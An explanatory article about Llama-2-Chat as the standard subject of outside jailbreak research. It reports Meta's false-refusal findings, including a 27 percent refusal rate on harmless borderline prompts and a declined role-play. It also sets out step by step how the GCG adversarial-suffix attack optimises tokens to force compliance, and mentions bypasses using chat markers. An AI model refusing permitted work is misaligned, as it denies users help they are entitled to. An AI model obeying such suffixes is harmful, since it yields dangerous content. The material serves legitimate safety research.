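# Llama-2-Chat as the default subject of outside safety experiments

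## Llama-2-Chat and how it was trained to refuse

Llama-2-Chat is a family of chat models that Meta released on 18 July 2023. Meta had trained the models at length to refuse harmful requests, and it let almost anyone download them in full. The best-known chat models with comparable safety training, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, ran only on their developers' servers. Llama-2-Chat let researchers at universities and small organisations examine the internals of a safety-trained model, retrain it, or search it for weaknesses. It became the usual subject of experiments on how robust safety training is. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes how Meta built the models and is the source of most of what outsiders know about their training.

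### Tokens, weights and fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word may be a single token, a rare one several. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each of them to come next. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of single steps:

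$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. The model produces a refusal the same way as any other answer, without a separate component that inspects the request and blocks it. After a harmful request, the tokens of a sentence like "I cannot fulfill your request" have a much higher probability than the tokens of a compliant reply.

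The weights are the numbers used in this computation, and the smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion of them. At each step of training, the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the desired token and computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would raise that probability. It then shifts each weight slightly in its direction. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, compute gradients for their own purposes and change the weights. Models whose weights the public can download are called open-weight models, while closed models are available only through their developer's product or programming interface (API).

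Meta trained Llama-2-Chat in two phases, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, Meta trained Llama 2 to predict the next token on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, about 90 percent of it English. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and safety training is the part of fine-tuning that makes the model refuse.

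Meta chose not to filter toxic material out of the pretraining text. Touvron and colleagues wrote that an unfiltered base model is more useful for tasks like detecting hate speech and needs fewer examples in later safety training. Meta therefore built the chat models from base models that produce toxic text fairly readily. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful language about social groups, the 70-billion-parameter base model gave toxic continuations 24.6 percent of the time, and fine-tuning reduced this to 0.01 percent in the chat model.

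### The release of July 2023

Meta (2023) published the weights (also called parameters) of both the base models and the chat models, each in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Meta also trained a 34-billion size and reported its test results, but did not release it because it lacked the time to red-team it sufficiently. Red-teaming means having people attack a system to find its faults before others do.

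Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* is generous on the points that matter most to researchers. Anyone who accepts the terms and gives Meta their contact details may use, copy, modify and redistribute the weights free of charge. This includes fine-tuning a model and publishing the altered version, provided a copy of the licence goes with it. On the day of the release, Fortune (2023) highlighted two restrictions. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence, which hardly affects university laboratories. The second restriction, which could affect research, bars anyone from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. Meta later dropped this condition, which is absent from its *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* of July 2024.

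It is less clear how another set of rules, Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, applies to safety experiments. The policy bars users from generating several kinds of content, including disinformation and content meant to incite violence, and has no exception for safety research. Read literally, it seems to rule out many attack experiments, which test whether the model can be made to write such content. Yet when Meta announced the model, it gave stress testing by outside developers and researchers as a reason for releasing the weights. As of 2026, Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page has an invitation for researchers to send a detailed request if their planned use of a Llama model is prohibited. The same site lists Llama 3, Llama 4 and the newer Muse models, but no longer lists Llama 2.

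Meta called the release open source. Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Fortune that it was not fully open source, though far more open than what came before. "Open-weight" is more accurate, because Meta did not release its fine-tuning data or the reward models described below. Outsiders can examine the finished chat model in detail and compare it with its base model, but they cannot rerun Meta's safety training with one step changed, so they depend on Meta's reports for the effect of any single step.

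### The safety training in order

Meta included safety training in both stages of turning the base model into a chat model. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to reproduce example answers, using 27,540 examples written by paid annotators. The second, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trained it towards answers that people prefer.

For the supervised examples, annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw unsafe answers from the model, then wrote the answers it ought to give. The prompts covered three areas of risk: crime, hateful or otherwise harmful behaviour, and advice that calls for a qualified professional. Annotators varied their approach, using tactics such as false premises, role play and misspellings. The answers were supposed to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and offer further information where possible. Meta stopped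 after a few thousand examples because the model was already writing more detailed safe answers than the average annotator.

**A safety reward model.** For the next stage Meta needed an automatic measure of safety. Annotators wrote more provocative prompts, compared answers from different versions of the model and marked the safer one. Meta used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. Training minimises the loss

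$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. (Meta's final version also demanded a wider gap where annotators had a stronger preference.) A separate reward model scored helpfulness, since the two aims sometimes pull in opposite directions and a single model might have confused them. The safety reward model agreed with annotators in 94 percent of cases where they had found one answer significantly better, but in only 55 percent where they had seen next to no difference. It was a good detector of gross violations and a poor guide to fine distinctions.

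**RLHF with adversarial prompts.** Meta then trained the chat model to score well, and mixed the provocative prompts in with ordinary ones. It used two methods. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the chat model trains on that answer as if a person had written it. Meta did this sampling only with the 70-billion model and trained the 7- and 13-billion models on the answers it selected. The small models thus learned to refuse partly by imitating the large one, and Touvron and colleagues left the effects of this for future work. The second method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), came in for the last of five rounds. It adjusts the model directly to raise the reward

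$$R(y \mid x)=\tilde R_c(y \mid x)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\tilde R_c$ is a rescaled score from one of the two reward models. Meta used only the safety score if staff had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score fell below 0.15, and only the helpfulness score otherwise. The second term is a penalty that grows as the new model's token probabilities $\pi_\theta$ move away from those of the model at the start of this stage, $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty keeps training stable and makes the model less likely to learn odd answers that score well with the reward model but badly with people.

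The last step, **context distillation**, relies on a model behaving more cautiously when told to. Meta put a preamble such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a provocative prompt and let the model answer. It then removed the preamble and fine-tuned the model to give the same answer to the bare prompt, so that it would be cautious without the instruction. For some categories of risk, the preamble also included an answer template, such as refusing first and then pointing to legal alternatives.

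Context distillation could also make the model's answers worse. When asked why people think the user likes fried chicken, a model trained this way declined to speculate and warned against stereotypes, while the same model without this step gave a reasonable answer. Meta therefore applied context distillation only to adversarial prompts, and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

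Throughout this process, Meta also had more than 350 people red-team the models, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, and fed their findings back into training. Over several rounds with the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that produced a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. At the lower rate, a tester still found one every two hours or so on average.

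### More safety data, more false refusals

Touvron and colleagues also tested how much safety data a model needs and how that data affects helpfulness. They held the helpfulness data fixed at about 0.9 million samples and trained six variants of the model with 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of about 0.1 million safety samples. The two reward models scored each variant's answers. As the share of safety data increased, the average safety score rose steeply and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score hardly changed.

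On these scores, safety training barely reduced helpfulness, but there are two reasons for caution. The scores came from Meta's own reward models, so the test used the same kind of standard that Meta trained towards. An average over ordinary prompts can also hide poor responses to the small share that only sound dangerous, as some of the published examples show. One prompt asked the model to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza an "abomination", and invited her out for a slice. The variant trained with half the safety data played along, but the variant trained with all of it declined the invitation and objected to the language, and the helpfulness score fell from 0.81 to 0.04.

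Touvron and colleagues counted false refusals, cases where the model turns down a legitimate request out of a misplaced concern for safety. They trained a classifier to spot refusals and ran it on the model's responses to the ordinary helpfulness test set and to 210 borderline prompts. The borderline prompts contain alarming words but ask for nothing harmful, such as a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet.

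| Test set | False refusals with the least safety data | False refusals with the most |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helpfulness prompts | 0.006 percent (1 case) | 0.05 percent (8 cases) |
| 210 borderline prompts | 15 percent | 27 percent |

At the time, the blog post *Llama We Doing This Again* dismissed the lower figure, a false-refusal rate of 0.05 percent, as absurd. A commenter correctly replied that it applied only to the helpfulness set. The ordinary prompts in that set seldom come near anything sensitive, so a low rate there is little evidence of how the model treats a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing a murder. For such requests, the borderline rate of about one in four is probably the better guide, although it comes from a small sample of 210 prompts chosen to be difficult. Meta conceded in the paper that its safety tuning sometimes "goes too far". Independent tests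 of over-refusal came later.

### The default system prompt

Part of the caution that early users met came from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message, rather than from the model's weights. Meta supplied one with Llama-2-Chat, and its example code used it by default. The prompt began "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and ruled out harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal content, among other things. It also instructed the model to explain why if a question made no sense, and not to give false information when it did not know the answer. Touvron and colleagues used the same text when they collected answers for human evaluation.

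Within weeks of the release, a notice in Meta's *Llama 2* code repository recommended removing the system prompt as the default setting. Users had complained about false refusals, and Meta said "overly broad instructions" to be cautious were one possible cause. The code kept the prompt as an optional example for people who wanted to experiment, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page also describes it as optional. A copy of the repository on the Chinese platform GitLink dates the last change to Meta's file of updates to 11 August 2023, less than four weeks after the release.

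Across experiments, the name "Llama-2-Chat 7B" can refer to the model with or without its default system prompt, and the choice affects how often attacks succeed.

The chat models take input with special markers around the user's message and another pair around the system prompt, while the base models take plain text. The copy of Meta's update file on OpenI, another Chinese platform, includes a warning that people had typed the markers into their own messages to get past the model's safeguards. Meta advised developers to strip the markers from users' messages, and to run separate safety classifiers on the model's output in any case.

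### Attack success rate and the judge

To find out how well a model refuses, researchers send it a list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. When they do so under some attack, the result is the attack success rate. With $N$ requests $x_i$ and the model's answers $y_i$,

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i,y_i)$$

where $J$ is 1 if the answer counts as a success for the attacker and 0 if it does not. The rule, person or model that decides this is the judge. Different choices of requests or of judge can give very different rates for the same model and the same attack.

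In Meta's own safety evaluation, three human raters scored each answer to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, a little under a third of which were multi-turn conversations. The scale ran from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and an answer counted as a violation if a majority gave it a 1 or a 2. On this measure, Llama-2-Chat did as well as or better than ChatGPT and the open models that Meta compared it with. The raters agreed closely, but they were applying Meta's content standards, which Touvron and colleagues acknowledged probably favoured Meta's models.

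Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers who test thousands of answers often use automatic judges. The simplest kind searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without them as compliance. Meta's red-teamers found that the earliest versions of the model tended to give unsafe answers without comment, but slightly later ones would call a request inappropriate and then fulfil it in the next sentence. A phrase-matching judge would count such an answer as a refusal, although a human rater would mark it as a violation. The judge can just as easily make the opposite error by counting an answer as compliance when it contains no stock phrase but is too vague or useless to help anyone do harm. Researchers can also have a second language model assess the request and answer together, which catches many of these errors but introduces that model's own mistakes.

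## Why outside researchers chose this model

### What outsiders could test before July 2023

Before Llama 2, researchers outside the large AI companies could not get full access to a safety-trained model. The models with safety training were closed, and the developers of open models had done little to make them safe. Touvron and colleagues cited this gap as a reason to release Llama-2-Chat. They wrote that several public base models already matched older closed ones such as GPT-3, but that the fine-tuning behind closed chat products was "often not transparent or easily reproducible", and that this held back alignment research elsewhere.

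Vicuna was the best-known open chat model. Its developers had fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA model on conversations with closed chatbots. Some contained refusals, so Vicuna learned to refuse by imitation, without a safety reward model or RLHF of its own. Koala, another chat model built on LLaMA, learned in much the same way. Guanaco also learned from example conversations alone.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) published *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* a month before Meta released Llama-2-Chat. They let two existing attack algorithms change up to 30 tokens of a user's message to make a model produce a chosen piece of toxic text. Neither algorithm succeeded more than 8 percent of the time on Vicuna, while the better one reached 84 percent on GPT-2, an older model with no training to chat or refuse. The low rates were poor evidence that fine-tuning had made Vicuna robust,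 because the algorithms also failed on test cases for which the researchers knew a working input existed.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced a stronger attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), on 27 July 2023, nine days after Meta released Llama-2-Chat. GCG uses a model's gradients to find adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to a request to make the model comply. It drew harmful answers from Vicuna on 99 of 100 test requests. Llama-2-Chat gave researchers a better-trained target for the same attack because it had undergone safety RLHF.

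### What the weights allow

A user of an API sends a prompt and receives an answer. Someone with the weights $\theta$ can also compute the exact probability that the model gives to any answer $t$ after any input $x$, and from it the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x,\theta) = -\log p_\theta(t \mid x)$$

Many experiments on Llama-2-Chat use this quantity. Its gradient with respect to the input shows how to change the prompt to make $t$ more likely, and GCG uses this gradient to choose candidate tokens for a suffix. Fine-tuning uses the gradient with respect to $\theta$.

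The table compares what researchers could do through an API in 2023 and 2024 with what they could do on their own copy of a model.

| Operation | Through an API | With the weights | Work that needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing gradients | No | For any input and any target answer | Searches for adversarial suffixes |
| Retraining | Only where the developer offers it, on the developer's terms | Any data and any loss | Removing refusals, and attempts to make them last |
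| Reading and editing activations | No | At every layer | The search for a refusal direction |
| Comparing the chat model with its base model | Rarely, as developers seldom offer both | Token by token | Studies of shallow alignment |
| Controlling decoding | Some sampling settings, and sometimes the first words of the answer | Every step | Prefilling and sampling attacks |
| Keeping one version | The developer can change or withdraw it | The files stay the same | Benchmarks and repeat experiments |

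Some companies' APIs gave outside researchers limited control over closed models. OpenAI sold fine-tuning, and Anthropic let developers write the opening words of Claude's answer. Some APIs returned the probabilities of a few likely tokens, which is enough to guide a random search for a working jailbreak prompt. But a fine-tuning customer supplies the examples, while the company controls the training procedure. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran the training themselves, so in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* they could test a defence that replaces the usual training loss with one that keeps the first few tokens of an answer close to the original model's.

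Results from closed models are also hard to interpret. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, reported figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but drew few conclusions from them, because OpenAI might have patched the models against known attacks without announcing it, and outsiders could not know which filters or system prompts were in place. *HarmBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and models, notes that the APIs for Claude and Google's Gemini included filters that users could not switch off. A refusal could therefore have come from the model or the filter. *HarmBench* also left out OpenAI's March 2023 model versions because OpenAI did not guarantee that they would remain available after June 2024.

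Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found in *JailbreakBench* that a well-known handwritten jailbreak prompt worked on 90 percent of requests to Vicuna and on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched this prompt because it was so popular, but only OpenAI could check. If they were right, the GPT results are weak evidence of how those models would handle a new prompt of the same kind.

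Fixed weights keep the model from changing between experiments. JailbreakBench also fixes the system prompts and sampling settings, because these can change the results too. Its code supplies the prompt format, always picks the most probable token and stops after 150 tokens by default.

### The reasons researchers gave

Researchers who explained their choice often pointed to how Meta had trained the model. By August 2023, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) had added an image-reading model built on Llama 2 to the experiments in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They considered Llama-2-Chat the most thoroughly aligned open model, and its training techniques the closest to those behind GPT-4 and Claude. Qi and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 and Google's Gemma throughout their paper for nearly the same reason, arguing that the safety training of these models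 was the closest to the technology in frontier proprietary models.

That claim is hard to check, because the closed labs did not publish their training in comparable detail. The only support the 2024 paper cites is the technical reports of Llama 2 and Gemma. Three of its eight authors worked at Google DeepMind and may have known more, but the paper does not use any such knowledge. Outsiders knew the general outline, because researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had described RLHF in 2022 papers, and Meta's report describes the same broad sequence. They did not know how much safety data the closed labs used, how they combined safety with helpfulness, or what they had changed since 2022. At least one difference was public. Anthropic had described constitutional AI, in which a model judges which answers are less harmful, while Meta used human annotators for this.

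The claim is more convincing if "closest" means closest among the models that outsiders could download. Of the 13 open models that Meade and colleagues examined, only the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families had safety training based on human or AI preferences, through RLHF or the related method of direct preference optimization. But *HarmBench* described similar training for the Chinese model Baichuan 2, whose developers filtered its pretraining data, then used red-teaming and reinforcement learning with a harmlessness reward model. Baichuan 2 never became a standard subject in the same way, so the training method alone probably does not explain the popularity of Llama-2-Chat.

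Others chose it because it was hard to break. *HarmBench* calls the three Llama-2-Chat models "a strong baseline defense" and reports that they were more robust to GCG than any other model before the paper's own adversarially trained one. This is a good reason for anyone developing an attack, since success against an easily broken model proves little, and it holds whether or not Llama-2-Chat resembles GPT-4 or Claude.

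A low initial attack success rate also makes increases easier to measure. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026) tests seven open models but does most of its detailed analysis on Llama-2-Chat 13B. Before the experimenters changed anything, attacks succeeded 14 percent of the time on that model and more than 80 percent of the time on several of the others. If a model already answers four harmful requests in five, an experiment has little room to show that some condition makes it worse.

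Some reasons are weaker. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) selected Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 and Llama 3 as "highly influential open-source models", so their earlier use was part of the reason for using them again. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) proved that a basic version of their suffix search converges when the model is mathematically smooth, and gave Llama 2 as the example. Many newer models have equally smooth activation functions, so the theorem is not specific to Llama 2, which was named because it was familiar.

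### Shared test sets, code and judges

Once the first papers had used Llama-2-Chat, later authors had a practical reason to use it too, because they could then compare their numbers with the earlier ones. JailbreakBench supports two open models as targets, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Vicuna 13B, and stores the attack strings that researchers have found for them. Its creators, Chao and colleagues, accept results on any model but suggest that every new submission include these two "for direct comparison with previous attacks".

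Researchers also built safety tools from Llama 2. The judge in *HarmBench* is a version of Llama-2-Chat 13B that the developers retrained on GPT-4's verdicts. They wanted a judge that would not change, and warned that a closed model might be altered or withdrawn within a year. Meta built Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, from Llama 2 7B, and Meade and colleagues used it as their judge. One defence in JailbreakBench uses Llama 2 7B to detect strings that look too improbable to be normal writing. A laboratory that ran these tools already had much of the code and hardware it needed to attack the chat model.

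Researchers also kept using established test sets. AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, was released with the GCG paper in July 2023. *HarmBench* counted only 58 distinct behaviours in it, and Meade and colleagues noted that 25 of the requests contained the word "bomb". Many researchers switched to a more varied selection of 50 requests. Three years later, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* still used 50 AdvBench requests for most of its experiments, alongside two other test sets.

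Even the justification for choosing the model passed from paper to paper. *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, February 2026) called Llama-2-Chat 7B "widely considered a strong baseline defense". That phrase and the sentence before it, about rounds of manual red-teaming, closely follow the description in *HarmBench* from two years earlier. The 2026 paper's own results only partly support the claim. Of the 11 earlier attacks run for comparison, six succeeded less often on the newer Llama 3.1 8B than on Llama-2-Chat 7B, and five succeeded more often. By 2026 the older model was still a reasonable test, but it no longer stood out as the hardest open model of its size to attack.

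### How often papers use it, and at what size

A survey gives a rough idea of how common Llama models are in this research. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, list 43 papers on jailbreak methods and the model families that each one attacked. They divide the papers into white-box work, which needs some access to the model's internals, and black-box work, which needs only its answers. Counting the entries gives these totals:

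| Family attacked | White-box papers (16) | Black-box papers (27) | All papers (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| GPT | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Vicuna | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Mixtral | 5 | 4 | 9 |

All 16 white-box papers used a LLaMA model, and in five of them LLaMA was the only family attacked. Researchers who needed only a model's answers used GPT models more often, but two thirds of them also included a LLaMA model.

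These figures set an upper limit for Llama-2-Chat. The survey's table uses one letter for the whole LLaMA family, so the 34 papers may include some that used only the first LLaMA or Llama 3. The 43 papers were chosen for the survey rather than sampled at random, and nearly all of them are about attacks. The count shows that white-box attack research in this period depended heavily on one company's models, but it does not measure model choice in papers on defences or on the internal workings of refusal.

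Researchers most often chose the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat. JailbreakBench supports only that size, and Qi and colleagues also used it in their 2024 experiments. Meade and colleagues tested 7B and 13B. Zhou and colleagues did their white-box work on 7B and used 13B and 70B only to test whether prompts selected on 7B also worked on larger models. HarmBench is unusual in testing all three sizes.

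Outside researchers chose Llama-2-Chat mainly because its smaller versions need relatively little computing power. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, the 7B model takes up about 14 gigabytes, the 13B model 26 and the 70B model 140. An A100, the standard research chip of the period, has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so the two smaller models fit on one chip, while the largest needs at least two just to run in this format. Computing gradients or retraining takes considerably more memory. Experiments can also be slow, even on the smallest model. According to *HarmBench*, GCG needed about 20 minutes on an A100 to produce a single test case for a 7B model. At that rate, the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench would take about 33 hours, and a researcher has to repeat the run for every variant of the attack.

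*HarmBench* compared sizes within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no correlation between size and robustness. This suggests that the 7B model is a fair guide to how often attacks succeed on the larger Llama-2-Chat models. It is a worse guide to which attacks succeed, since Meade and colleagues found that suffixes made for 7B did not reliably work on 13B, or the reverse, even though Meta had trained both in much the same way.

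### Later open models

Newer open models have partly replaced Llama-2-Chat in this role. The most direct successor is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model of similar size from July 2024. Zhou and colleagues tested it beside Llama-2-Chat 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B Instruct. Gemma offers much of what first attracted researchers to Llama 2, since Google published both a base model and a version with safety RLHF. Mistral 7B, by contrast, can show how an attack performs against light resistance. *HarmBench* found no specific safety measures in its training, although it does refuse the most blatant requests.

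Shared tools are now drawing researchers to newer models, as they once did to Llama 2. Research groups have published large sets of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2. These are small networks that break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Training a full set is expensive, so researchers who want to study refusal in terms of these features have good reason to pick a model that already has one. Researchers also use newer models to support their experiments. JailbreakBench uses Llama 3 70B as its judge, and *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* used a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 to help write its attacks.

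DeepSeek-R1 has become a research subject too, and for some questions Llama-2-Chat cannot replace it. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Wu and colleagues describe attacks that exploit this, for example by turning a harmful request into a series of reasoning tasks or copying pieces of the model's reasoning back into the prompt. Meta did not train Llama-2-Chat to reason at length before answering, so researchers who study how such reasoning affects refusals need a newer model.

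## Adversarial suffixes found with gradients

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the best-known attack that needs a model's weights. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou and colleagues tried it on Vicuna and the newly released Llama-2-Chat. GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix of 20 tokens and changes it one token at a time to make the model more likely to comply. The finished suffixes usually look like gibberish, although some contain recognisable fragments of instructions.

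### The loss

A chat model that has begun its answer by agreeing tends to carry on and give the harmful content, for reasons that a later section covers. Zou and colleagues used this tendency to turn the attack into a minimisation problem. For each request $x$ they wrote an affirmative opening $t$, which starts with "Sure, here is" and then restates the request. They then searched for the suffix $s$ with the lowest loss

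$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\log p_\theta(t\mid x,s).$$

The loss is close to zero if the model is almost certain to begin its response with $t$, and large if a refusal is far more likely.

Zou and colleagues considered two other targets. One was a complete harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers, and the model may be more likely to write some than others. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted suffixes that work on many. The other target was the first token alone, "Sure". The search could then succeed with a suffix that cancels the request, for instance by telling the model to ignore it and write a joke. Restating the request in the target makes this less likely, though it can still happen.

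### Searching over tokens

An attacker trying to fool an image classifier can change every pixel's brightness slightly in the direction the gradient gives. Text does not allow this, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. There are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes in Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Even an attacker who changes only one token at a time has 640,000 options at each step, far too many to try.

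GCG uses the gradient to decide which of these options are worth trying. The token at position $i$ corresponds to a vector $e_i$ with 32,000 entries, one for each token in the vocabulary, all of them 0 except for a 1 at the entry for that token. Although real inputs contain only whole tokens, the attacker can treat these entries as continuous numbers and compute the gradient $\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$. Each entry of the gradient roughly estimates how the loss would change if the corresponding token stood at position $i$. One gradient computation therefore ranks every possible replacement at all 20 positions.

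The ranking is rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. GCG therefore uses it only to draw up a shortlist, and then measures the real effect of some of the replacements on it. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and, for each position, shortlist the tokens that should lower the loss most.
2. Pick 512 replacements at random from the shortlists. Each gives a candidate suffix that differs from the current one in a single token.
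3. Run the model on every candidate and compute its exact loss.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again from there.

Most of these ideas were already in AutoPrompt, a method from 2020. At each step, AutoPrompt chooses one position and tries replacements only there, while GCG compares replacements across the whole suffix. With the same number of candidates per step, AutoPrompt made Llama-2-Chat 7B produce a specified harmful text word for word in 3 percent of cases, and GCG did so in 57 percent.

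The same procedure can search for one suffix that works on many requests. Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests and chose the replacement that lowered the total most. They introduced the requests one at a time, waiting until the current suffix worked on the earlier ones before introducing the next. They could also add up losses across several models, as long as the models divided text into the same tokens.

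The full search for a single request ran for 500 steps, so it took up to 256,000 model evaluations, plus 500 gradient computations. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, put the number of evaluations for a search on two models at 513,000, and estimated that GCG required five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision.

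These requirements explain why GCG suited open-weight models. Closed models' APIs didn't provide gradients. Even a search without gradients would have required sending hundreds of thousands of nearly identical harmful requests to a company that could charge for them, log them and close the account. A researcher could run GCG on a copy of Llama-2-Chat 7B with only a suitable chip and enough time.

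### Results on Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna

Zou and colleagues compared the 7B versions of Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna in two kinds of test. In the harder one, the attack had to make the model write a specific harmful text word for word. These texts averaged 16 tokens, and the user's entire message consisted of the 20 attack tokens. In the other, the attack had to make the model attempt a harmful request, in any wording.

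| Test | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful text | 57 percent | 88 percent |
| Single request, with a suffix of its own | 56 percent | 99 percent |
| One suffix for 25 requests, tested on the same 25 | 88 percent | 100 percent |
| The same suffix, tested on 100 unseen requests | 84 percent | 98 percent |

Llama-2-Chat was harder to attack in every test, so Meta's safety training had made a difference. But adding 20 tokens still made it answer most of the harmful requests, almost all of which it had refused in ordinary use.

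Llama-2-Chat was also more useful than Vicuna for comparing attacks, because their success rates differed more on it. On single requests to Vicuna, AutoPrompt succeeded 95 percent of the time and GCG 99 percent. On unseen requests to Llama-2-Chat 7B, one AutoPrompt suffix succeeded 35 percent of the time and one GCG suffix 84 percent. Two other published algorithms never succeeded more than 1 percent of the time on Llama-2-Chat.

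Surprisingly, the table shows that a shared suffix worked on Llama-2-Chat for 84 percent of requests not used in the search, while suffixes tailored to a single request worked only 56 percent of the time. Searching over 25 requests may produce a more general suffix. Chance may also have contributed, because the 56 percent covers 100 separate searches and the 84 percent comes from a single suffix. A later replication, described below, suggests that this suffix was unusually effective.

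### Which models the transferred suffixes came from

The paper became famous mainly because its suffixes also worked on closed models. In the transfer experiments, Llama-2-Chat was one of the targets. Zou and colleagues made two of the suffixes using Vicuna 7B and 13B, and a third using those two models plus Guanaco 7B and 13B, then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests. Readers sometimes assume that these suffixes were made using Llama-2-Chat, because the paper also reports direct attacks on that model and its abstract mentions it alongside ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

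| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with no suffix | 1.8 percent | 8.0 percent | 0.0 percent |
| Better of the two suffixes made on Vicuna | 34.3 percent | 34.5 percent | 0.0 percent |
| Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 percent | 29.1 percent | 1.8 percent |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6 percent | 46.9 percent | 2.1 percent |

The most widely quoted figures, in the last row, count a request as answered if the model complied when any of four strings was added: the three suffixes and a longer one that joined them. This is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker could do, since trying four strings is easy, but it overstates how well any one suffix transferred. The best result for a single short suffix was 47.4 percent on GPT-3.5 and 34.5 percent on GPT-4.

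Success also depended heavily on the target. The same set of suffixes worked on 47.9 percent of requests to an early version of Claude but on only 2.1 percent of requests to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues noted that Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may have made it an especially good stand-in for OpenAI's models. They also found that success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the open models kept shrinking. This suggests that the suffix was becoming too specialised to the open models.

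These results date from 2023, and the GPT models tested were that year's March versions. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it, and expected their published examples to stop working soon.

Developers of closed systems could also screen prompts for the suffixes. In September 2023, Jain and colleagues tested a filter that measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. The filter caught practically every GCG suffix in their tests on five open chat models, none of them Llama-2-Chat. When they changed the loss to favour fluent text as well, GCG could not find suffixes that were both fluent and effective, and its success rate fell to or below that of requests with no suffix. However, the filter also rejected between 6 and 9 percent of ordinary prompts on average. It was of little use for an open-weight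 model, because anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out.

### The replication on 13 open models

The 2023 paper did not test whether suffixes made on Llama-2-Chat would work elsewhere, and most of its open targets had no safety training based on preferences. Meade and colleagues examined both points in 2024 with 13 open models. For each source, which could be one model or a combination, they ran GCG three times on 25 varied AdvBench requests and stopped each search after at most 24 hours. With Llama Guard as the judge, they reported for each suffix the increase in attack success rate

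$$\Delta \text{ASR}=\max\left(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}}\right)$$

so that a model which already answered some of the requests would not make a useless suffix look effective.

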